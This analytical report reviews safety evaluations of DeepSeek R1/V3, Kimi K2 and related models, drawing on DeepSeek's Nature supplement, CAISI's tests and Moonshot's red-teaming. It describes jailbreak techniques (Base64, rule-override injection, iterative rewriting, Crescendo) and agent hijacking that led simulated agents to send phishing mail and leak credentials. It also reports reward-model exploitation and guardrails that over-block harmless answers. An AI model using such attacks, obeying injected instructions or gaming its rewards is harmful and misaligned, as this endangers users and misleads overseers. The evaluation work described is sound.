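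A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer "unsafe", "safe" or "rejected". An unsafe answer broke ethical or safety standards. A safe one dealt with the question, acknowledged the risk and gave suitable warnings. "Rejected" meant that the model gave an unhelpful refusal or that a guardrail blocked the exchange. DeepSeek considered a rejection worse than a safe answer, because a good answer can explain the risk to the user.

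| Share of answers | Unsafe: discrimination | Unsafe: illegal acts | Unsafe: harm to people | Unsafe: ethics | Unsafe: all | Rejected: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 14.1% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 7.2% | 12.3% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 22.5% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
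| V3, no guardrail | 20.3% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| V3 with guardrail | 8.1% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| R1, no guardrail | 19.7% | 28.9% | 32.5% | 16.9% | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with guardrail | 9.1% | 6.6% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 27.3% |

Without its guardrail, R1 had the highest unsafe rate of any model, at 25.2%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o. The gap is about 36 of 1,120 questions, which could be due to chance or to mistakes by the judge. DeepSeek reported that the judge agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample of answers, but did not give the sample's size. If the judge were wrong 5% of the time, about 56 labels would be wrong for each model.

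R1's unsafe rate on questions about illegal acts was 28.9% without the guardrail, the highest in the table, and 6.6% with it, lower than Claude's or o1's. DeepSeek's statement that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on these questions is true only with the guardrail.

DeepSeek's results for other companies' models reflect both the model and any guardrail around it. R1 with its guardrail is therefore best compared with Claude or o1, which people use as services. Someone choosing a model to download would learn more by comparing R1 without its guardrail to Qwen2.5, another company's open-weight model. Qwen2.5's unsafe rate was 13.8%, a little over half that of R1 without its guardrail.

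### What a refusal is worth

For its tests in other languages, DeepSeek combined the three labels into one score. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. The final score is the percentage of available points earned.

R1's results on the 1,120 questions can serve as an example. Without the guardrail, 25.2% of its answers were unsafe and 5.6% were rejections, which leaves 69.2% safe. With the guardrail, 8.5% were unsafe and 27.3% were rejections, which leaves 64.2% safe. DeepSeek's formula turns these into the following scores:

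Without the guardrail: 69.2 + (0.8 × 5.6) = 73.7%

With the guardrail: 64.2 + (0.8 × 27.3) = 86.0%

The score rose by about 12 points even though the share of safe answers fell by five. Most of the new rejections replaced unsafe answers, but rejections rose by 21.7 points while unsafe answers fell by only 16.7. The five-point difference, or about 56 questions, suggests that the guardrail also blocked answers the judge would have accepted.

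The value given to a refusal therefore determines how much the guardrail appears to help, or whether it appears to help at all.

| Credit for a refusal | R1, no guardrail | R1 with guardrail | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 64.2% | −5.0 points |
| Four-fifths, as in DeepSeek's language tests | 73.7% | 86.0% | +12.3 points |
| Full, as in the public benchmarks | 74.8% | 91.5% | +16.7 points |

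DeepSeek's choice to give refusals four-fifths credit is defensible for risky questions, since refusing to explain how to make a bomb is a good outcome and should earn some credit. But DeepSeek did not report how often the guardrail blocks ordinary, harmless conversations, so readers can't tell how much the extra safety inconveniences users.

### Fifty languages

DeepSeek used AI, with human checks, to translate its questions into 50 languages. It translated the full set into widely used languages and a sample into the others, producing 9,330 questions in total.

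R1 scored 74.2% without its guardrail, about the same as V3 (75.3%) and GPT-4o (75.2%). With the guardrail it scored 85.9%, compared with 88.3% for Claude. The guardrail raised R1's score in every language, but DeepSeek did not explain how a keyword list works in 50 of those languages.

DeepSeek called a language "high-risk" for a model if the model scored below 60% in it. R1 had no high-risk languages, even without the guardrail. V3 without its guardrail had one, Somali, and GPT-4o had two, Tibetan and Amharic. R1's lowest score was 66.8%, in Vietnamese.

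This is a good result for R1, because a model trained mostly on Chinese and English could easily have had a serious gap in some other language. But the 60% threshold is lenient, since a model that never refused could give unsafe answers to 40% of the questions in a language and still avoid the label. With an average of about 187 questions per language, chance could also affect any single score considerably.

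### Jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with its own test questions. The judge used the same three labels, with revised instructions to help it spot manipulation.

| Share of answers | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
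| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| V3, no guardrail | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with guardrail | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1, no guardrail | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with guardrail | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Without the guardrail, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak prompts and rejected 1.9%. This largely supports Cisco's January finding that R1 was very easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek's rate may be lower than Cisco's 100% because DeepSeek paired questions and templates at random instead of searching for a wording that worked.

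Cisco's results had not shown that R1 was less safe than other open-weight models, but in DeepSeek's tests, Qwen2.5's unsafe rate was 29.7%, about a third of R1's and roughly level with GPT-4o's.

DeepSeek nevertheless concluded that open-weight models face "more severe jailbreak security challenges" than closed ones because copies that people run themselves have no guardrail. That explains why the downloaded model is so much more exposed than DeepSeek's service, but not why R1 did so much worse than Qwen2.5 and V3, whose weights are also public.

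The comparison with V3 is especially informative because DeepSeek built both models from V3-Base. Cisco had no such comparison when it suggested that reasoning training might weaken safety, and DeepSeek's figures give the idea some support. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), outside researchers had already reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3 and asked whether reasoning training was responsible. They also showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

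But R1 and V3 differ in more than reasoning, and o1, also a reasoning model, again did best among the other companies' models. DeepSeek may have given R1 too little safety training. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains details missing from the January preprint. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In R1's last stage of training, it used rewards of this kind for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward models instead of improving. DeepSeek published 21 ability scores for each of five versions of the model, from R1-Zero to the finished R1, but no safety scores for the earlier versions. Those would have shown whether the reasoning training made R1 less safe and how much the safety training helped.

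With the guardrail, R1's unsafe rate was lower for jailbreaks (4.3%) than for plain questions (8.5%). DeepSeek did not explain this odd result. A likely reason is that jailbreak templates add text that can match the keyword list, and V3 has instructions to look for tricks. If so, the 4.3% is a fair measure of how well the guardrail handles familiar templates, but a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker who kept rewording a request until it avoided the keywords.

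### DeepSeek's conclusions and advice

DeepSeek ranked the models by how often they gave unsafe answers to its plain questions. V3 with the guardrail was in the safest group, and R1 with the guardrail was in the next group with Claude and o1. R1 without the guardrail was in the bottom group with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek called both "relatively unsafe models".

*DeepSeek-R1* uses gentler wording in its short safety statement, describing R1's own safety as "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's, and rising to a "superior standard" with the guardrail. The comparison with GPT-4o is reasonable for plain questions and the language tests but badly misleading for jailbreaks, where GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 30.4% and R1's was 85.9%. The statement does not indicate how large that difference was.

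In the statement, DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo the model's protections.

DeepSeek advised anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar guardrail and adapt the rules to their needs. This is good advice, and the published instructions give developers a starting point. Developers would still have to write their own keyword list and pay for a second model to do the reviewing. DeepSeek's reviewer, V3, is as large as R1, though a developer could use a smaller one. Following the advice also wouldn't stop people who download R1 to misuse it.

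### What DeepSeek left out

These tests all check whether R1 gives unsafe or biased answers, or refuses when it should not. None measures how much R1 would help someone trying to do harm. The supplement contains no capability tests for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and none in which R1 tries to carry out a cyberattack. The 40 questions on cybercrime check only whether R1 responds safely and don't test whether any instructions it gives would work.

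This is a serious omission given DeepSeek's warning that reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable. A capability test could have measured this effect and would also have helped settle Dario Amodei's claim about R1 and bioweapons.

DeepSeek did not test whether R1 could act on its own over long tasks, deceive people or resist being shut down. The lack of autonomy tests is easier to excuse than the lack of deception tests, because DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not yet use tools such as search engines. A model can deceive people without tools, and OpenAI had published deception results for o1 before R1 came out. DeepSeek may have examined some of these risks privately. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a newspaper report that the company had evaluated "frontier" risks without releasing the results.

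DeepSeek warned about fine-tuning but did not fine-tune R1 to test how easily its refusals could be removed or what it could do without them. It also gave no safety results for the six smaller distilled models. These two omissions matter particularly for a downloadable model. DeepSeek also gave no separate results for R1-0528, a newer version that was already public.

### Criticism and peer review

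Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University criticized the paper in a commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. In a blog post about the commentary, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, Peng calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that "it is all static testing", whereas real attackers will keep looking for ways in. Peng also complains that DeepSeek disclosed too little about its training data and did not discuss who is responsible when the model produces harmful content.

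Peng is right that the tests are static. Even in the jailbreak test, DeepSeek took templates from a fixed collection, and it described no attempt to adjust an attack after R1 refused. This matters most for the results with the guardrail, where an attacker who adapts could probably do much better than 4.3%, just as new attacks had done in CAISI's agent hijacking tests. The criticism matters little for the downloaded model, because its unsafe rate of 85.9% is already close to the maximum.

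"Very thorough" fairly describes the content tests, which cover far more subjects and languages than Cisco's 50 requests. It is too generous for the evaluation as a whole, which has no capability tests.

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that this was "a very welcome precedent", because it is hard to judge a system's risks if its developer keeps the process private. DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to the reviewers, including R1's safety and the kinds of data it was trained on. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, told tech360.tv that the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing. Peer review therefore seems to be part of the reason DeepSeek disclosed as much as it did.

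Peer review is weaker evidence that the safety figures are correct, because reviewers can ask for a clearer method or an extra table but do not normally repeat a company's experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. He was talking mainly about how DeepSeek trained the models to reason, not about their safety. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the weights. To repeat the in-house tests, they would also need DeepSeek's questions, jailbreak templates and instructions to the judge, which the safety report describes but does not reproduce in full.

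The worst figures are still credible, because DeepSeek had nothing to gain from exaggerating how often R1 gave unsafe answers and Cisco's results had pointed the same way. The figures with the guardrail deserve more caution, because they make DeepSeek's own service look better and depend on a keyword list that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Eight months late

DeepSeek did at least some of this work after it released R1's weights in January 2025. It recorded the HELM scores in April, and one of the comparison models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not exist until February, so those comparisons cannot have influenced the decision to publish the weights. DeepSeek describes its 1,120 questions as a tool for monitoring its models, so it may have run them on R1 earlier, but it gave no date for those tests.

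The delay made the report much less useful. A company deciding in January whether to put R1 into a product might have added a guardrail or chosen Qwen2.5 if it had known that R1 would give unsafe answers to most jailbreak prompts. By September, many such companies had already built their products.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades AI developers on openness, gives DeepSeek a zero for risk evaluation in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The zero is fair under CRFM's rules, which give the point only to developers that test a model before release and publish the results when they release it. But CRFM's explanation, that DeepSeek provided "no information" about risk evaluations, is wrong, and CRFM cites the same *Nature* supplement elsewhere in the report. DeepSeek also scores zero for naming outside evaluators who saw the model before release and for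 showing how much its safety training reduced the risks. The *Nature* supplement would not have changed either score.

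## The US government's assessment of DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025, 13 days after DeepSeek's *Nature* paper came out, the US government published its own tests of three DeepSeek models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models by a government agency. Unlike DeepSeek's own report, the tests covered how easily attackers can hijack an agent that runs on a DeepSeek model and how capable the models are at cyberattacks.

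### The agency and its instructions

CAISI ran the tests. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agency was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

The study followed from America's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy that directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. According to NIST's announcement of the findings, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, possible security flaws and "malign foreign influence". The study therefore includes findings on price, popularity and politics as well as security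 tests.

CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with three closed American models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) and with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Many were public, such as SWE-bench Verified for software engineering and three mathematics contests (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

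CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, says it ran all the models this way, which can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4 because their makers don't release the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more plausible setup for a later study, in which the agency used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services and ran the Chinese ones on its own servers.

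### Hijacked agents

CAISI ran the hijacking tests with AgentDojo, a public framework for staging attacks with simulated tools and data. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on "U.S. frontier models". In these simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away the user's login details.

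R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the comparison CAISI chose was the most favorable to DeepSeek. This ranking also implies that V3.1, the newer and more capable model, was less secure than R1-0528.

As with Enkrypt's elevenfold figure, the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. But R1-0528 cannot have followed the attacker more than 100% of the time, so the American models' average was at most 100 ÷ 12, or about 8.3%. Press accounts of the full 69-page report give some of the rates. Ticong gives figures for stolen two-factor codes, the short codes that people type after a password. An unsigned trade summary, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, gives figures for phishing.

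| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | "Frontier" models: rate not given | NIST |
| Hijacking, stealing two-factor codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking, sending phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% | Daily Security Review |
| Jailbreaks, headline figure | R1-0528: 94% | "Reference" models: 8% | NIST |
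| Jailbreaks, range | 95% to 100% | 5% to 12% | Ticong |

DeepSeek's rate for stolen codes is about nine times the American models' rate. Phishing has no ratio because the American models' rate is zero. These results don't contradict the headline figure, because that average combines several kinds of attack and the three hijacking rows describe three different DeepSeek models. The absolute rates are more useful to a business. An agent that sends phishing emails in about half of all attempts should not read strangers' messages unsupervised, however the American models perform.

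NIST's announcement does not name the models in either American group. "Frontier models" probably means GPT-5 and Opus 4, since GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss were cheaper and generally weaker. NIST uses "reference models" more broadly, including for the model that cost 35% less to run than V3.1. Axios identifies that model as GPT-5-mini, so the 8% figure for jailbreaks may include the smaller models too.

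The ratio also depends on which attacks CAISI used, as its earlier tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown. If an attacker could hijack GPT-5 half the time, DeepSeek's rate could be at most twice as high. The 12-fold gap is a good guide to how the models handle the tested attacks, but it would probably shrink against an attacker who designed new attacks for each model.

The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* applies the 12-times figure to jailbreaking instead of hijacking. This is nearly correct by coincidence, since the jailbreaking rates were 94% and 8%, a ratio of 11.75, but the two kinds of attack have different victims. In *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions. By then DeepSeek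 had released V4, which was not in the study.

### Jailbreaks

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using what NIST calls a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models responded to 8%. Ticong describes detailed answers on phishing and malware, and gives a range of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek. The 94% figure is just below that range, so the range can't cover all of R1-0528's results. It may cover R1 and V3.1, or only particular kinds of request.

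NIST's announcement does not include the number of requests CAISI sent, but the gap is so wide that the number hardly matters. If CAISI had sent only 50, as Cisco did in its test, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 83% to 99% for R1-0528 and 2% to 19% for a single American model with four failures.

The result also agrees with DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for R1 without its guardrail. CAISI's figure is new information because DeepSeek had published no separate safety results for R1-0528. The weakness evidently remained after four months of further work on R1.

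The announcement does not say how often R1-0528 complied with the same malicious requests without a jailbreak, which would have shown how much of the 94% was due to the jailbreak.

### What a jailbroken model could do

DeepSeek had published no test of how much R1 could help with a cyberattack, so CAISI's cyber scores filled a gap. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws, and Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests. In December 2025, CAISI reprinted many of its scores alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

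| Tasks solved | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 35.5% | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 56.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 83.8% |
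| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 73.3% | 58.3% | 84.3% |

By CAISI's scores, DeepSeek's models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, but they were improving quickly. R1-0528 solved more than twice as many Cybench tasks as R1, which was released only four months earlier. A jailbroken V3.1 would therefore have been more useful to a hacker than a jailbroken R1.

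GPT-5's Cybench score needs a small correction. CAISI reviewed transcripts of the test and found three instances of GPT-5 looking up a solution online and none of R1 or R1-0528 doing so. The test had 40 tasks, so the three lookups could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1, even if each was on a different task and GPT-5 had only one try per task.

The DeepSeek scores may also be too low. CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives the models different instructions, software and computing budgets. If the same is true of its cyber tests, a determined attacker could get better results from V3.1 than CAISI did.

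The key findings in the announcement do not cover biological or chemical weapons, deception, or resistance to shutdown. Dario Amodei's claim about DeepSeek and bioweapons therefore still had no public test supporting it.

### Does openness explain the gap?

Some of the gap might come from comparing downloadable models with closed ones. Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" open-weight models, argues this in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a hostile essay about the study. He asks why CAISI left out Llama and Mistral, and suggests that including them would have shown that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones.

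Hartford overlooks that the study included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. If gpt-oss was among the reference models for the jailbreak test, its result must have been far below DeepSeek's. The four models averaged 8%, so none could have exceeded 32%, even if the other three scored zero. Ticong reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would put gpt-oss much lower than 32% if the range includes it. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offers no test results. A persistent expert may well find it easy to jailbreak even if a common technique fails.

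DeepSeek's own jailbreak test points the same way. Qwen2.5 is both open-weight and Chinese, and it did far better than R1 without its guardrail.

Hartford has a point about Llama. Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time in Cisco's January test, almost as often as R1. If CAISI had included it, an American model would probably have done badly too, and the contrast between the two countries would have looked less clear.

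The gpt-oss scores also make it less clear that the American model was the safer one to release, because it solved more of both sets of cyber tasks than V3.1 did. Since gpt-oss refuses more requests, someone who only types prompts would probably get less help with a cyberattack from it. But someone who can modify the weights to remove the refusals might get more help, because the underlying model is better at hacking.

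Other developers can also make an open-weight model safer. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version by Huawei and Zhejiang University that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

### Communist Party narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match Chinese Communist Party positions. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

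The rates behind that ratio are modest. Ticong reports that V3.1 echoed such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was thus about twice that of the American models in English and four to six times as high in Chinese. This should concern a company that uses V3.1 to answer questions about Taiwan, but probably matters little to one that uses it to write software.

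This finding concerns political content, not dangerous capability or loss of control. Repeating Beijing's account of a border dispute does not make a model better at making weapons or more likely to resist its operators. R1-0528 was the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, but CAISI later called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. A single "safety" grade would hide both results.

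The political behaviour is also partly a legal requirement. Remler notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". The China Unicom researchers treated R1's evasive reply about a disputed reef as safe, but an evaluator in Washington could reasonably mark the same kind of reply as censorship.

Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the political slant must come from the model rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. People who downloaded R1 therefore got the slant without DeepSeek's guardrail.

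Hartford complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The published findings include no such test, which would have shown whether every model leans towards its home government, but it would not have made the DeepSeek result wrong. The Action Plan had called for an assessment of foreign influence, and CAISI provided one.

### The missing guardrail

DeepSeek could fairly object that CAISI tested its models without the protection that users of its app receive. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 with its guardrail gave unsafe answers to only 4.3% of the jailbreak prompts, so on DeepSeek's own service R1-0528 might have resisted common jailbreaks about as well as the American models did. CAISI probably tested the American models with their guardrails on. It says it left them on in the security and safeguard tests of its 2026 study, and warns that results from a Chinese developer's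 own service could differ from CAISI's.

The comparison was therefore uneven for GPT-5 and Opus 4 but fair for gpt-oss, which people also download without a guardrail. It was useful to a company deciding whether to download V3.1 or pay for GPT-5, but not to someone choosing between the DeepSeek app and ChatGPT. NIST did not explain any of this in its announcement.

The objection is weaker for hijacking. DeepSeek's guardrail checks the user's message for keywords, but in a hijacking attack that message is innocent and the malicious instructions are hidden in an email or web page. The guardrail could easily miss them, and DeepSeek has published no test showing that it would catch them.

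R1's hijacking results, including the 37% for stolen codes, also call for caution, because DeepSeek had not prepared R1 to use tools and had written that it could not yet do so. Businesses do connect such models to tools, however, and R1's model card did not warn them about hijacking.

### How neutral was the agency?

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

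Lutnick's statement goes well beyond the tests. CAISI examined three models from one Chinese company, which is too little to judge foreign AI in general. "Dominates" is also too strong for the performance results. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but Opus 4 did worse than V3.1 on both the science and mathematics tests in the table above. CAISI's researchers, however, called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review.

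Hartford calls the study a "political hit piece" and stresses that it has no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights, though the announcement doesn't allege any. Hartford also suggests that readers run a DeepSeek model on their own machine and watch their network traffic to confirm that it sends nothing to China. This is a sensible check for spyware, but it wouldn't reveal the weakness that CAISI found. An agent with access to email can send a user's passwords to a criminal if it follows instructions in an attacker's message, even when the model runs on the user's own computer.

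Hartford agrees with CAISI's main security finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributes it to a smaller budget for safety training. DeepSeek's own figures also support the finding, so readers don't have to trust the US government to accept it.

Private benchmarks are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check the questions or the marking. Keeping some tests private is reasonable, since developers might otherwise train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The lack of outside checking matters most for the CCP narratives, because someone had to decide which claims were misleading and the US government had an obvious interest in the result. It matters least for hijacking, because AgentDojo is public and anyone can run it on DeepSeek's weights.

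Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 in the same week as the study, which could have made some of the results out of date. But people were still downloading the older models. According to NIST, DeepSeek downloads had grown nearly 1,000% since January, or about elevenfold.

In 2026 the dispute shifted from how CAISI tested models to whether it could publish its results. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. In June, officials told the agency to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, calling NIST's experts a "trusted resource"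 and citing the DeepSeek study as helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026).

Political control over publication can mislead readers even when every published number is right, because officials could withhold reports that flatter a Chinese model or embarrass an American one. There is no evidence that this happened with the DeepSeek study. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 offers some reassurance, because it found that the Chinese model resisted attacks better than its Chinese rivals. But according to NIST's page for the agency under its newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission now includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which fits awkwardly with evaluating models impartially.

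### Kimi K2 Thinking, without a safeguards test

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published an evaluation of it on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable model from any Chinese developer at the time of release, though still behind the leading American models.

CAISI measured ability in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. It described the model as only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied at 40.0%, but understates the gain on CVE-Bench, where the share of tasks solved rose from 36.7% to 50.5%.

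The agency also repeated its political test with a larger set of questions, so the new scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek study. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

Few people had adopted the model. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

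CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reports how the model answered questions about Chinese politics, but it contains no jailbreak or hijacking results. A company considering the model could not learn from it whether a stranger's email could take control of the model. Ten weeks earlier, CAISI had found very large gaps between DeepSeek and American models on both tests, and it already had the methods and the American scores for comparison. Moonshot designed its Kimi K2 models for use as agents, where hijacking does the most harm.

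CAISI gave no reason for the omission. Time pressure may have contributed, since the evaluation appeared only 36 days after the model's release. Remler complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late, and wants one within 72 hours of each release. Such a short deadline could encourage CAISI to leave out the slower security tests. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 again concentrated on capability and cost, while the GLM-5.2 report two months later covered both hijacking and jailbreaks.

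## What other Chinese releases disclosed, 2025 to September 2026

CAISI published no jailbreak results for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Moonshot had published some for the original Kimi K2. Few Chinese releases came with as much. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases by nine leading Chinese developers up to September 2026 and found that about one in a hundred had any safety results published by launch day.

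### Moonshot's test of Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights in July 2025. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), revised in February 2026, has a short section on red-teaming. The report cites a leaderboard ranking from 17 July, after the release, so the red-teaming results were not available on release day.

Moonshot used Promptfoo, a program that writes attack prompts and analyses the replies. Moonshot chose 47 subjects, grouped under harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. It paired every subject with every attack method and generated three prompts for each pair, or six where the pair worked in both English and Chinese. People also reviewed the results, and a single reviewer marked each test set to keep the marking consistent.

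The simplest method was to make the request directly. Promptfoo could also encode the request in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, or add text telling the model to disregard its rules (prompt injection). In an iterative jailbreak, the program keeps rewriting a request to find wording that works. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages.

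Moonshot ran the same tests on two DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen3. The bottom row of the table below shows a simple average over all 25 combinations of group and method. Moonshot did not calculate this average.

| Pass rate, higher is safer | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, plain request | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Crime, prompt injection | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
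| Crime, iterative jailbreak | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Crime, Crescendo | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |
| Security, plain request | 77.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 90.1% |
| Security, iterative jailbreak | 43.9% | 61.0% | 43.9% | 78.0% |
| Average of all 25 results | 84.0% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 89.1% |

Kimi K2 passed every test that used a plain request about crime but failed more than 40% of the time against the two most elaborate attacks. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both results, because the 100% pass rate alone would have been very misleading about how well the model resists determined misuse.

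Moonshot highlighted one of Kimi K2's best results, a 92% pass rate on harmful content under iterative jailbreaks, where the other models scored between 67% and 75%. It did not mention that Qwen3 did better on average. The average is crude, because it gives the privacy tests the same weight as the crime tests, but Qwen3 also beat Kimi K2 in four of the five groups. The exception was misinformation, which includes tests of whether a chatbot endorses a competitor's products.

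The samples were small. The crime group had 11 subjects, so six prompts for each would make 66 per attack method, and most of the published percentages fit that number. Kimi K2's 57.6% would then be 38 passes out of 66, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 70%. That interval is too wide to distinguish Kimi K2 from Qwen3, but both clearly resisted this attack better than the DeepSeek models.

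Chemical and biological weapons were one of the 11 crime subjects, which suggests about six prompts per attack method. Moonshot did not report results for these prompts separately, so a reader cannot tell how many the model refused. For comparison, *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report for an unrelated open model with a similar name, describes a safety test with 14,700 samples from 72 datasets and gives results by type of risk.

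Moonshot also warned that some prompts may lose their harmful meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A model could then pass because the question no longer made much sense, so the pass rates for elaborate attacks may be somewhat too high. Moonshot did not state whether it ran the models from their weights or through hosted services, so it is unclear whether guardrails helped any of them.

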